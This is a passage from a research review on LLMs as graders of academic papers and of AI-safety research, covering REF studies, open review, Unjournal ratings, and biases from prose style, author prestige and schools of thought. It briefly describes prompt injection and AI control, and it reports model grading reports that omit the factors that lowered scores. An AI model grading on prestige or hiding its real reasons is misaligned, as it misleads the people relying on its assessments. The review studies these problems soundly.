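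Several things other than independent judgement could help explain why the 0.830 is higher than the other figures. ChatGPT's averages and the REF-based scores come from the same UK articles, while the lists rate each journal on everything it publishes. If a journal's UK articles are unusually strong, its ChatGPT average and REF-based score can both rise while its place on the lists stays the same. Averaging over at least 50 articles also removes much of the random error. If ChatGPT favours the topics or phrasing of strong departments, this would also raise its agreement with a score built from departmental results.

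A partial correlation, which removes what two measures share with a third, is more informative. After controlling for the REF-based score, ChatGPT's correlation across the 43 journals is about -0.40 with CABS and 0.06 with ABDC. If ChatGPT had drawn heavily on either list, some positive correlation with that list should have remained. The lists are therefore less likely to have influenced these scores, though 43 journals is a small sample. A grader that receives a full PDF, with the journal's name on the first page, could behave differently. Researchers could test this by adding the correct journal name to some abstracts and a more or less prestigious one to others.

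## Open peer review and The Unjournal's paid evaluations

A model had to work out where a REF or business journal article came from before any remembered rating could help it. Open peer review removes that step. Some conferences and journals post each paper with its reviewers' scores and comments, so a model can learn the title, the abstract, the score and the reasons for the score from a single web page. No other reference ratings are so directly exposed. Open review scores are also attractive to researchers because each one belongs to a named paper, so they don't have to substitute a departmental average.

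### Scores posted beside the paper

Thelwall and Yaghi (2024), in *Evaluating the Predictive Capacity of ChatGPT for Academic Peer Review Outcomes*, tested GPT-4o mini on 250 papers from each of three sources. F1000Research publishes submissions immediately, then adds signed reviews that approve the article, approve it with reservations or reject it. Reviewers for the journal SciPost Physics can rate validity, significance, originality and clarity. The third set came from the 2017 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, so these papers are closer to AI safety than those in the REF studies. Thelwall and Yaghi gave the model each venue's instructions to reviewers and averaged the results of 30 runs.

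The model's scores based on titles and abstracts had a rank correlation of 0.38 with the ICLR reviewers' scores. For SciPost Physics, the correlations ranged from 0.08 for clarity to 0.25 for validity and originality. For F1000Research, the correlation was zero. Using the full text raised the ICLR correlation to 0.46. Thelwall and Yaghi report that an earlier test on ICLR 2017 papers by Zhou, Chen and Yu (2024) found a lower correlation for full papers (0.091) than for titles and abstracts (0.282). Thelwall and Yaghi's correlations are probably higher than a normal batch of submissions would give, because they chose papers to cover the range of reviewers' scores as evenly as possible.

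They call it "a major conceptual limitation" that all these scores are public, since the model might have learned them in training. They took the ICLR scores from a dataset that other researchers had compiled for reuse, so those scores were available in more than one place.

With the full text, the model's average was exactly "approved with reservations" for 244 of the 250 F1000Research articles, although reviewers had rejected 50 outright and fully approved another 50. This gives some reassurance, because a model that had memorized many of those verdicts would have departed from its default more often. Reviewers gave 75 of the ICLR papers about 3 or 4 on a nine-point scale, and the model scored 30 of those above 8, so it can't have been reproducing the reviewers' scores for those 30.

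Vaguer memories are harder to rule out. By 2024, the ICLR papers had been out for seven years and some could have become well known, so the model could have learned that a paper was influential without learning anything about its reviews. The reviewers lacked this hindsight, so it would help the model agree with them only if they had recognised which papers would matter. Memory also doesn't easily explain why giving the model the full text improved the ICLR correlation, since a title should be enough to prompt recall. For a model as small as GPT-4o mini, the text probably mattered more than memory, but the study didn't test this.

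Posted reviews also include the reviewers' reasons. *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared the strengths and weaknesses that models and experts identified in 676 papers from OpenReview, a website that hosts public reviews for many machine-learning conferences. In such a comparison, a model could do well by repeating an objection from its training data, even if it couldn't find a similar flaw in a new paper.

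### Separating old reviews from new ones

ICLR takes place every year, so researchers could repeat the economists' comparison of results from before and after a model's training cutoff. If agreement fell for the later papers, but a model trained after both sets of reviews were online showed no such fall, that would suggest that the first model was relying on memory. Thelwall and Yaghi could have tried a small version of this comparison, because they collected the F1000Research and SciPost reviews in July 2024, nine months after GPT-4o mini's training cutoff. However, they don't report results for the newest articles separately.

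An easier check is to ask the model whether it has seen the paper or knows its review comments, as *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) does in its ICLR reviewing prompt. A "yes" is a good reason to exclude the paper, but a "no" is weak evidence that it hasn't, because models store information about papers that they can't state when asked.

*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) uses dates more directly, though for finance papers. Its main sample is 276 papers presented at conferences in 2024. GPT-4o scored each paper four times, and the researchers checked whether the paper appeared in one of the top three finance journals within two years of the conference. Most of that period falls after GPT-4o's training cutoff. They also excluded three papers for which GPT-4o or GPT-5 could name the journal and whose submission or publication predated that model's cutoff. This removes the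 clearest cases of recall. However, well-known authors may find it easier to publish in top journals, so a model that recognised them could predict publication without judging the paper.

### GPT-5 Pro and The Unjournal's evaluators

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science and publishes their evaluations. It doesn't accept or reject papers. Each paper usually has two evaluators, who receive $350 to $450 each, according to the research project's *Grant Proposal*. They rate the paper from 0 to 100 on seven criteria, including an overall assessment. A rating of 80 means the paper is better than 80% of the serious research in its area that the evaluator has come across in the past three years. Evaluators also give a range for each rating that they think is 90% likely to contain the true value.

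*Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5 Pro 60 papers as PDFs, with a prompt based on the evaluators' guidelines. The model evaluated each paper once, and had to write an assessment of about 1,000 words before giving its ratings. Human ratings were available for 45 of the papers. On overall quality, the model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.517 with the average human rating. Pairs of human evaluators correlated at 0.432.

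They also tested five other models. An online appendix titled *Results* compares four of the six models on the same 33 papers, with correlations of 0.553 for GPT-5 Pro, 0.477 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.447 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.309 for GPT-4o mini. On all 45 papers, GPT-4o mini's correlation was only 0.116, so adding a dozen papers can change the correlation a lot.

### Human agreement as a benchmark

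A model's agreement with experts is hard to interpret without knowing how well the experts agree with each other. For example, *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025) found an average overlap of only 38.6% between the papers that an LLM-based system and human reviewers accepted for WASA, a computing conference. Two groups of human reviewers might not have overlapped much more.

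The Unjournal's ratings show how well experts agree with each other, because most papers have at least two evaluators. If a model agrees with one expert as well as another expert would, it may be about as informative as a second expert. GPT-5 Pro's correlation of 0.517 is not directly comparable with the human figure of 0.432, because Klotzbücher and colleagues compared the model with the average of about 1.9 evaluators per paper, which is less noisy than one person's rating. Averaging raters raises a grader's correlation, as averaging a model's runs does, and here it raises it by a factor of about 1.17. After correcting for this, they get 0.444, almost the same as the human figure.

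These estimates are too uncertain to show whether GPT-5 Pro is somewhat better or somewhat worse than a typical evaluator. The 95% confidence interval for human agreement runs from 0.13 to 0.66, and the interval for GPT-5 Pro's uncorrected correlation runs from 0.26 to 0.70.

The result also depends on the measure. Rank correlation ignores the size of the differences between ratings, but Krippendorff's alpha takes them into account:

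α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ.

Here Dₒ is the average squared difference between ratings of the same paper, and Dₑ is the difference expected by chance. As with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The table gives rank correlations for up to 45 papers and alphas for the 33-paper sample. The GPT-5 Pro columns compare the model's ratings with the average human rating, without the correction.

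| Criterion | Human pairs, ρ | GPT-5 Pro, ρ | Humans, α | GPT-5 Pro, α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | 0.432 | 0.517 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.400 | 0.388 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Methods | 0.362 | 0.536 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.179 | 0.459 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Logic and communication | 0.225 | 0.276 | 0.47 | -0.12 |
| Open science | -0.033 | 0.125 | 0.27 | -0.07 |
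| Relevance to global priorities | 0.130 | 0.429 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

GPT-5 Pro does better than the human pairs on six of the seven criteria by rank correlation but on only three by alpha, and its alpha for overall quality is well below theirs. This could happen if the model put papers in roughly the right order but rated them too high or too close together. Human agreement on relevance to global priorities also changes from 0.13 to 0.41 between the two measures and samples, so the benchmark is unstable.

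Even matching a second evaluator exactly would be a limited achievement for GPT-5 Pro. If ratings are roughly normally distributed, two evaluators whose ratings have a rank correlation of 0.432 will agree on which of two random papers is better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. To apply the same standard to AI-safety papers, we would first need to know how well safety researchers agree with one another.

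Klotzbücher and colleagues suggest using models as supplementary raters, but agreement alone doesn't show how much an extra rater adds. If the evaluators' errors are independent, one evaluator's ratings would correlate at about 0.66 with the quality they are all trying to judge, the average of two at 0.78, and the average of three at 0.83. A model could provide the same gain as a third evaluator if it was equally accurate and its errors were independent of theirs. But a model that copied the average of the first two would add nothing, even though it would agree perfectly with that average.

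On relevance to global priorities, GPT-5 Pro's ratings correlate at 0.429 with the average human rating. This is surprisingly close to the 0.47 or so that even a perfect grader would normally reach, given that human pairs correlate at only 0.130 on this criterion. Leakage could explain the result, but chance is more likely, because with about 37 papers the confidence interval for human agreement runs from roughly -0.20 to 0.44.

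### Compressed ratings and missed criticisms

GPT-5 Pro's overall ratings averaged 80.6, compared with 74.2 for the human evaluators. When the humans rated a paper very high or very low, the model usually gave it a more moderate rating. Klotzbücher and colleagues suggest that this is because its training discourages extreme answers. On the 33 shared papers, GPT-5 Pro's ratings averaged 5.1 points higher than the humans' and Claude Opus 4.6's averaged 7.6 points lower, so the two models' scores aren't directly comparable.

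Compressed ratings are a particular problem for picking out the very best papers. *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (2026) similarly found that several models were good at distinguishing articles that experts had recommended from ones they had not, especially after fine-tuning, but much worse at matching the experts' finer ratings and comments.

The Unjournal project also examined whether a model raises the same criticisms as human evaluators. GPT-5.2 Pro listed the most important problems in each of 14 papers, and the researchers compared its lists with the main criticisms from the human evaluations, using GPT-5.2 Pro again to judge which ones matched. Coverage is the share of the human criticisms that the model also raised, at least in part. Precision is the share of the model's criticisms that match a human one. The project's page on critiques, also titled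 *Results*, warns that low precision doesn't necessarily mean the model's other criticisms were wrong, because the human list includes only the criticisms that The Unjournal's managers considered most important.

The proposal describes some early examples, which the researchers had not yet checked carefully. For a review of studies on child development, the judging model reported coverage of only 40%. The human experts had asked whether a questionnaire was valid in India and whether the clinical cutoffs were appropriate, while the grader's comments were mostly about the statistics of combining studies. Human reviewers at Sheffield had shown a similar advantage in field knowledge.

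High coverage could be misleading too. Human evaluators placed a paper on forest regeneration at the 50th percentile, while GPT-5 Pro placed it at the 87th, yet the judging model reported 88% coverage. When the researchers looked more closely, the grader seemed to have missed the very important human criticism that the study's predictions relied on data from the same period as the outcomes. The judging model had matched this criticism to comments about whether the results would apply elsewhere. For a forecasting paper, it reported 90% agreement between a human criticism of a unit-conversion error and the grader's comment about a question's wording. Such matches will overstate how many human criticisms the grader found, so people need to check the judging model's matches.

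### Testing on papers that nobody has rated

The Unjournal's ratings are public, and Klotzbücher and colleagues write that they can't fully rule out that the models saw them in training. They told the models not to use existing evaluations or the reputations of a paper's authors. But a similar instruction made almost no difference when economists told GPT-4o to ignore data from after a given date.

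GPT-5 Pro can't have been reproducing the ratings of most papers, because its overall ratings differed from the human averages by 10.3 points on average. But if its own judgement would give a correlation of 0.30 with the human ratings, recalling the ratings of about 14 of the 45 papers could still raise this to 0.517.

GPT-5 Pro's training data ends in September 2024, and the papers date from 2017 to 2025, so the researchers could look separately at evaluations published after the cutoff. The sample is too small to support strong conclusions from this check. With 20 papers, a correlation of 0.44 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.74.

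In *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang (2025) planned a better test, which was to test models on papers still under evaluation, before any human ratings were public. In April 2026, Klotzbücher and colleagues still described this as future work, calling The Unjournal's upcoming evaluations a "live testing lab".

In such a forward test, the researchers would choose the model and prompt, turn off web search and record the model's ratings before the human evaluations appeared, then compare the two sets of ratings. The model couldn't recall the human ratings because they wouldn't exist yet. The evaluators would also have to work without seeing the model's ratings or using a language model themselves. Otherwise a model could influence the human ratings, which would also inflate agreement.

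Forward tests are slow and expensive. In the proposal, each set of human evaluations costs about $1,700, and the collection would grow from 55 papers to between 105 and 135. Even with 50 new papers, a correlation of 0.44 between a model's ratings and the human ones would have a confidence interval of about 0.18 to 0.64.

A forward test also can't rule out that the model is grading papers by their authors' reputations. The Unjournal often evaluates papers from prestigious working-paper series, and the model receives the PDF, so it may see the authors' names and know about their earlier work. The evaluators may know these things too. If the evaluators' ratings correlated at 0.44 with how famous the authors are, a grader that ranked papers only by fame would do about as well as GPT-5 Pro, and would do just as well on papers nobody had rated yet. A working paper may also have attracted attention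 online before its evaluation, and the model may have learned about that.

Researchers can avoid both problems by writing new papers for the test. *ReviewerGPT?* (2023) tested GPT-4 on 13 short papers with deliberately inserted errors, and GPT-4 found the errors in seven. It had no earlier ratings to recall and no real authors to recognise. This design works well for testing error detection, because the researchers know what the errors are. It is less suitable for testing whether a model can judge a paper's importance, which has no known correct answer.

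## Graders that respond to style, names and schools of thought

A grader can agree with experts without having learned their ratings or judging research well, if it responds to features that tend to accompany good work, such as technical prose or a famous university. A forward test can't rule this out, because new papers have these features too.

### Complex prose and claims of novelty

In their study of style, Kousha and Thelwall measured how complex the writing was in 99,277 REF abstracts and compared this with ChatGPT's scores, averaged over three models. Their main measure was the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs:

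grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

In six health and life-science fields, they also had Thelwall's own estimates of the scores for 500 individual articles per field. ChatGPT's scores correlated more strongly with grade level in every field.

| Field | Grade level and ChatGPT's scores | Grade level and Thelwall's scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical medicine | 0.329 | 0.124 |
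| Public health | 0.218 | 0.037 |
| Allied health professions | 0.291 | 0.072 |
| Psychology | 0.294 | 0.137 |
| Biological sciences | 0.058 | 0.019 |
| Agriculture | 0.342 | 0.168 |

(The paper's own table lists these figures under syllables per word, but its text gives them for grade level, so two of its tables have probably swapped labels.)

Noise explains part of the gap, because one person's single score is less consistent than an average of many ChatGPT scores. If Thelwall's scores correlated with another assessor's at 0.3, removing the noise would raise his correlation for clinical medicine from 0.124 to 0.124/√0.3, or about 0.23, which is still below ChatGPT's 0.329. In public health, the same correction would raise his correlation from 0.037 to only 0.07, compared with 0.218 for ChatGPT.

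ChatGPT seems to respond to complex prose, or to something that goes with it, more than Thelwall does. Kousha and Thelwall did not test whether the prose itself affects ChatGPT's scores. Abstracts with long words may describe different kinds of research, and ChatGPT may favour that research rather than the words.

The comparison across all 34 UoAs is harder to interpret because it uses the departmental-mean proxy. In clinical medicine, grade level correlated at 0.353 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.069 with the proxy, but the panel's grades would themselves correlate with the proxy at only about 0.226. If complex writing is related to departments only through the quality of their articles, the estimated correlation between grade level and the panel's grades is 0.069/0.226, or 0.31, and most of the gap disappears. Using the proxy doesn't so easily explain differences in sign. Grade level had a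 significant negative correlation with the proxy in six fields, including philosophy (-0.112), but with ChatGPT's scores in only one.

A grader that understood nothing and ranked clinical medicine articles by grade level alone would achieve a correlation of 0.069 with the proxy, about half the 0.134 that GPT-4o mini achieved by reading the abstracts. But if complexity were the only link between ChatGPT's scores and the proxy, they would correlate at about 0.02 (0.353 × 0.069). Complexity therefore explains a small part of the agreement, though a model could also respond to many other features.

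AI graders may also respond to claims of novelty. In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) searched almost the same set of abstracts for 282 phrases such as "the first attempt" and "an innovative approach". The 17.5% of abstracts with at least one such phrase scored between 0.08 and 0.11 of a star higher on average, depending on the main panel. In the panel that includes computing, ChatGPT-5 mini scored them 0.103 higher for originality, 0.027 higher for significance and 0.009 lower for rigour. The phrases themselves may raise the scores, but authors whose work really is new are also more likely to say so.

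Kousha and Thelwall describe several experiments that avoid this ambiguity by rewording papers without changing the research. M. Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to make the novelty claims in 120 ICLR 2026 submissions bolder or more cautious. Bolder claims generally raised the scores that five LLM reviewers gave, and more cautious claims generally lowered them, although the effects varied between models. Kaneko (2026) repeatedly paraphrased the abstracts of 640 manuscripts, using LLM reviewers' scores as feedback and trying to preserve the meaning. Three models then rated the papers higher, even though they received the full text and only the abstract had changed. Wording can therefore change some models' scores, at least for machine-learning papers.

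### Year, country and journal

In *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Kurt (2025) had ChatGPT 4o-mini score 117,650 articles from 26 fields. They sampled five years between 2003 and 2023, used only journals that had published in all five, and took equal numbers of articles from each journal in each year. The model received each article's title and abstract but not its date.

Newer articles scored higher. The average score rose from one sampled year to the next in 101 of 104 comparisons. The correlation between score and year ranged from 0.077 in mathematics to 0.306 in business and averaged 0.181. Year still had a significant positive effect in all 26 fields after the researchers controlled for abstract length and the first author's country.

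Research may have improved over those 20 years, or the model may judge a 2003 paper's originality by what it has learned about later work, whereas a human assessor can allow for the date. Thelwall and Kurt recommend dividing each score by the average for its field and year. This prevents newer papers from ranking higher just because they are new, but it also removes any real improvement from the scores.

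Differences between countries are similarly ambiguous. Articles with Canadian first authors scored higher than the baseline in every field, and articles from most other large publishing countries also tended to score higher. India was the main exception. Articles from English-speaking countries had no clear overall advantage. The researchers could not separate bias from real differences in research quality, such as those that might result from funding.

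Articles with longer abstracts also scored higher in all 26 fields, significantly so in 23. Much of this effect disappeared when Thelwall and Kurt added the journal's citation rate to the analysis, because highly cited journals tend to publish longer abstracts. Together, year, country and abstract length explained only about 12% of the variation in scores within a field.

### Different names on the same paper

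Experiments can separate reputation from quality by changing the author's details and leaving the paper unchanged. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) did this with 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half accepted and half rejected. Nine models reviewed the full text of each paper under the name of one invented author from either one of eight highly ranked universities, such as MIT, or one of eight lower-ranked ones, such as the University of Lagos. Some of the models may have learned the reviewers' public scores, but that can't easily explain a difference between universities, because each paper is the same under every name.

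The researchers compared each paper's ratings under every pairing of a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked university. They used both the whole-number rating from 1 to 10 and a weighted rating, which averages the possible numbers by the probability the model assigns to each. These are the results for accepted papers from four of the models:

| Model | Rating | Higher-ranked university wins | Lower-ranked university wins | Tie |
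| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | Whole number | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | Whole number | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Whole number | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Weighted | 56.8% | 27.7% | 15.5% |
| Ministral 8B | Whole number | 4.3% | 1.5% | 94.2% |
| Ministral 8B | Weighted | 68.6% | 26.6% | 4.8% |

All nine models favoured the higher-ranked universities. Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that training has hidden this preference in the whole-number ratings without removing it. A simpler explanation is that whole numbers hide any small difference. The weighted ratings have two decimal places, so a win can be as small as 0.01 of a point. The 68.6% figure therefore indicates a consistent preference, but not necessarily a large one. Weighted scores also ranked REF articles slightly more accurately than ordinary scores did, so a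 more sensitive grader may pick up more of both quality and prestige.

Adding an author to a paper changed some of Gemini's decisions, and the university's rank affected how many. Compared with a version that listed no author, Gemini switched from accept to reject for 17.5% of papers when the listed author was at a lower-ranked university and 10.3% when the author was at a higher-ranked one, a difference of about 7 percentage points. Across the four models with published figures, this difference ranged from about 2 to 7 points.

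Every model also rated a paper higher in at least 20% of comparisons when its author had 100 publications at top venues instead of none, and rarely rated it lower. The results for gender were mixed.

In the university comparison, the models may have been responding partly to nationality rather than only to prestige. The researchers matched authors' names to each university's country, and the lower-ranked group includes universities in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam and Zimbabwe.

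Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, found that models rating economics papers had a preference in the same direction. They collected 8,910 evaluations of 330 papers, varying the author's gender, prominence and institution. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta rated papers significantly higher under the names of top male economists or elite institutions than the same papers without names.

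Human reviewers also favour well-known authors, so a grader that does the same would agree with them more closely. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe an experiment in which Huber and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers a finance paper co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 22.6% recommended rejection, compared with 48.2% of those who saw no name and 65.4% of those who saw only the lesser-known author's name.

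These experiments measure how models use reputation when they can see names, and removing the names would prevent this. The REF graders saw no names, so any effect of reputation on their scores must have come from recognising the article or from the abstract's topic, methods and style. Swapping names can't measure either of these effects.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues' other experiment is closer to the REF studies. Four models rated anonymised articles from 100 economics journals, and the ratings fell steadily with the journal's rank. The models may have recognised better research, or only the subjects and style that top journals prefer. The researchers chose articles they considered too recent to be in the training data. But they note that most economics papers circulate as preprints first, so a model could have trained on an earlier version.

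### Rival schools in sociology

Experts in some fields disagree about what good research is. Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda (2025), in *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?*, tested whether ChatGPT 4o-mini favours one school of sociology over a competing one. For their first study, they asked ChatGPT 5 to name eight pairs of opposed schools and write database searches for each. The searches found 1,490 articles. Thelwall classified 200 of these without seeing their labels and found that only 66% belonged to the intended school. A second study used five better-defined pairs and 3,940 articles, and 87% of a checked sample belonged to the intended school.

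The model scored each article with five different prompts, five times each. One prompt was neutral. Two told the model to hold the beliefs of the article's own school, and two told it to hold those of the rival school. In each of these pairs, one prompt also told the model to oppose the other school or value it less. The REF guidance stayed the same throughout.

In the first study, most pairs of schools received similar average scores with the neutral prompt. This is only weak evidence that the grader was fair. No expert had rated the articles, so one school's sample could have been better than the other's. ChatGPT also gave most articles 3*, which would bring the averages closer together.

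Telling the model to follow an article's own school of thought made little difference to the score, but telling it to follow the rival school often lowered the score. In the second study, the prompt that favoured the rival and devalued the article's school produced the lowest average score for seven of the ten schools, even though it described the schools' beliefs without naming them. The clearest case was interpretive sociology, which studies how people create meaning in everyday life. Its articles scored much lower when the prompt told the model to believe that science can measure social facts objectively. Marxist and materialist-feminist articles showed no such penalty.

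Thelwall and colleagues found no report in which the model justified a low score by the article's school of thought, even though they knew their instructions had lowered the scores. One report instead recommended "deeper theoretical engagement". These sociology results show that a report can omit something that changed the score. An institution's quality could therefore have affected ChatGPT's scores for REF articles, even though Thelwall and Yaghi had noted in ChatGPT's favour that its reports never mentioned it. Some reviews in the name-swap study did state such influences, including one that reads, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign."

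If someone chooses a grader's prompt by how well its scores correlate with a panel's, and most of the panel belongs to one school of thought, the best-scoring prompt may be one that favours that school. In a field with rival research agendas, such as AI safety, the grader would then mark down work on the other agendas.

### When a cue stops working

A grader that responds to style or prestige may be useful where those cues track quality. Complex prose was associated with higher scores from Thelwall in all six health and life-science fields. But the relationship can change between groups of papers. Even within REF2021, reading grade level correlated with the departmental mean score at 0.177 in agriculture and -0.163 in modern languages and linguistics.

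Abstract length correlated with ChatGPT scores in opposite directions in two samples. Among the REF's clinical medicine articles, longer abstracts received lower scores, with a correlation of -0.311. In Thelwall and Kurt's wider sample of medical journals, longer abstracts received higher scores, even within individual journals, where the correlation averaged 0.195 in 2023. The studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but the samples also differed in ways that could reverse the relationship. UK departments had selected the REF articles as their best work, and many medical journals limit abstract length. The wider sample included short case reports and journals with translated abstracts.

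Papers by people outside universities, or for readers who prefer plain language, could differ even more. An independent researcher might post a careful study in short sentences, list no affiliation and make no claim to novelty. If a grader relied on complex prose, affiliations and novelty claims, it would mark the study down, even if the grader's scores had closely matched those of UK panels. Someone with a weak paper can use a language model to make the prose more complex and the claims bolder with almost no effort.

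## Graders of AI-safety research

The main REF validations cover journal articles that UK universities chose to submit for 2014 to 2020. AI-safety research is mostly newer, comes from many countries, and often appears as conference papers, preprints or forum posts. REF panels also judge whether a paper is original, significant and rigorous, while safety researchers and funders mainly want to know whether it will make advanced AI less dangerous.

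### How safety papers differ from REF articles

Most AI-safety research is too recent to have been assessed in REF2021. An online tracker lists 2,328 safety papers among the 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 to 2026. Only 35 of the safety papers date from 2019 or 2020, while 999 come from ICLR and ICML in 2026.

Even the conferences give only a partial picture, because much safety work appears only as preprints, reports and blog posts. The tracker lists just nine papers on AI control, the study of how to prevent harm even when a model is working against its developers. It lists five on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the problem. A grader that did well on conference papers would still be untested on much of what safety researchers read.

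Thelwall's study of ChatGPT scores for conference papers comes closest to safety research in format. Thelwall concludes that ChatGPT is a reasonable alternative to citations for conference papers too new to have many, and most safety papers are that new. But the study had no quality ratings, and in machine learning citations are a poor substitute for them. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) compared reviewers' quality scores for papers accepted at NeurIPS 2014 with their citations seven years later and found no significant correlation, though this may be partly because accepted papers cover a narrow range of quality. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) also found only a weak overlap between review scores and citations, so a grader's scores could match citations and still differ from reviewers' ratings.

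*TastyBench*, an early-stage project, found frontier models "quite bad" at predicting from summaries how quickly papers would gain citations. However, its creators suspect that citation speed is a flawed measure of good research.

### Quality and expected reduction of risk

A simple formula shows how academic quality and usefulness for safety can come apart. Let p be the probability that the danger a paper addresses is real, r the probability that its results are right, u the probability that AI developers act on them, and b the reduction in risk if they do. The expected reduction is then

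V = p × r × u × b.

The REF's rigour criterion is relevant to r, and its significance criterion is partly relevant to u because it includes influence on practice. Neither is very relevant to p or b.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If the logarithms of the four factors are independent and have equal variance across papers, each correlates with log V at 1/√4, or 0.5. Even a perfect judge's scores for whether results are right would correlate with expected risk reduction at only 0.5. A grader whose scores correlated with log r at 0.4, and whose errors were unrelated to the other factors, would reach 0.2.

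In practice, the factors are probably not independent, because careful researchers may also be better at choosing real dangers, which would raise both figures. The formula also leaves out papers that increase risk, for example by helping developers build more capable models before anyone can control them. A rigorous and influential paper of that kind could do more harm than a weak one.

### Reasons to expect transfer

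A paper with wrong results is unlikely to reduce risk, whatever its topic, and many of the skills needed to spot wrong results apply across fields. Like any other machine-learning experiment, a safety experiment needs suitable comparisons, enough data and conclusions that follow from the findings. GPT-4o's scores correlated positively with the departmental-mean proxy in almost every REF field, including computer science. Most safety papers are much more like computer science papers than philosophy papers are like chemistry papers, so it would be surprising if a grader that worked in nearly every field failed completely on safety research.

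Outside the REF, *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared models' preferences between research plans with the majority view of three experts on 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts 75.3% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9% and Claude 4 Sonnet only 50.0%, so the choice of model matters. Gemini's kappa was just 0.27, which implies that about 64% agreement would be expected by chance.

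*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) compared an LLM judge with 50 paid participants on pairs of AI-written research reports. The participants had computer-science expertise or an advanced degree in AI. The judge agreed with individual participants 68% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 58% of the time. This is encouraging, but there were only ten pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for the judge's agreement rate runs from 54% to 80%.

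A grader could filter out papers with weak methods without understanding risk, leaving safety researchers to decide which of the rest matter. Only its judgement of rigour would need to transfer to safety research, although a filter that relied on style could still discard a careful forum post.

### Reasons to doubt it

The purpose of an evaluation can change the ranking completely. In *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT*, Nunkoo and Thelwall (2025) had ChatGPT 4o-mini score 1,566 journal articles, each with at least one author in Mauritius. One prompt used the ordinary REF criteria, another kept originality and rigour but defined significance as significance for Mauritius, and a third covered only the article's value to the country.

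The scores for value to Mauritius had almost no correlation with the ordinary quality scores, and in the social sciences the correlation was slightly negative. Redefining significance instead produced scores that still correlated very strongly with the ordinary ones. The ranking may likewise change little if a user adds to the REF prompt that "significance" means reducing AI risk. To get a different ranking, the user may have to drop the academic criteria and ask about risk directly.

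Asking directly could introduce a new cue, though. In each of the three large subject groups, Nunkoo and Thelwall examined the 50 articles with the highest value scores relative to their quality scores, and the 50 with the lowest. Mauritius was mentioned in the title or abstract of 48, 47 and 50 of the highest articles, and 1, 0 and 0 of the lowest. Research about Mauritius is probably more useful to Mauritius, so the scores may reflect good judgement. But a grader asked about AI risk might also favour abstracts that mention catastrophic risk, and any author can add a sentence about that.

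Nobody rated the articles' value to Mauritius, so the study can't show that ChatGPT judged it accurately. The needs of a small island economy may also differ more from academic quality than the needs of AI safety do. But the study does show that a grader that predicts REF-style quality well won't necessarily rank articles well for another purpose.

Much safety research concerns AI systems that don't exist yet, so graders may have no later results to judge it by, whereas REF panels could often see what had happened to a paper since publication. Safety researchers also disagree about which dangers are real, and an AI grader's scores may depend on which side its prompt favours. In sociology, a prompt could make ChatGPT mark down articles from a rival school of thought.

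### TASTE and its research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied the question more directly in *TASTE*. Their benchmark, the AI Safety Taste Evaluation, measures how often a model and an experienced safety researcher prefer the same research proposal.

The researchers started with 93 human-written proposals for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship in empirical AI safety whose areas include AI control and model organisms. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, and the researchers added some of their own. After filtering, 45 questions remained. Claude then drafted, selected and rewrote proposals over several rounds to produce 135 new ones, three for each question.

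One question is about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. A team's defences score well in tests but fail against new kinds of attack after release, and the question is what research would help. Suppose there are two hypothetical proposals, one to add thousands of attacks to the test and another to study why test scores fail to predict failures in use. Both could be original, well designed and important by REF standards. The larger test may be more useful if attackers mostly reuse a few tricks, but it will soon be out of date if they keep inventing new ones. To choose between the proposals, a grader needs a view about how attackers behave, which the proposals may not supply.

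Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They scored each proposal from 1 (a typical language-model idea) to 5 (an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). Their instructions were to think like mentors choosing projects that would help advanced AI go well, and to penalise proposals that repeated well-known public work but not those with small, easily fixed faults. After scoring alone, they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

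For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. They also limited each proposal to ten appearances. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. The correct answer for each pair was the proposal that researcher preferred.

### How much the researchers agreed

Before discussion, the researchers barely agreed on which of two proposals was better. The table shows how often a researcher's preference matched those of the two colleagues who discussed the same proposals separately. Preferences chosen at random would match 50% of the time.

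| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
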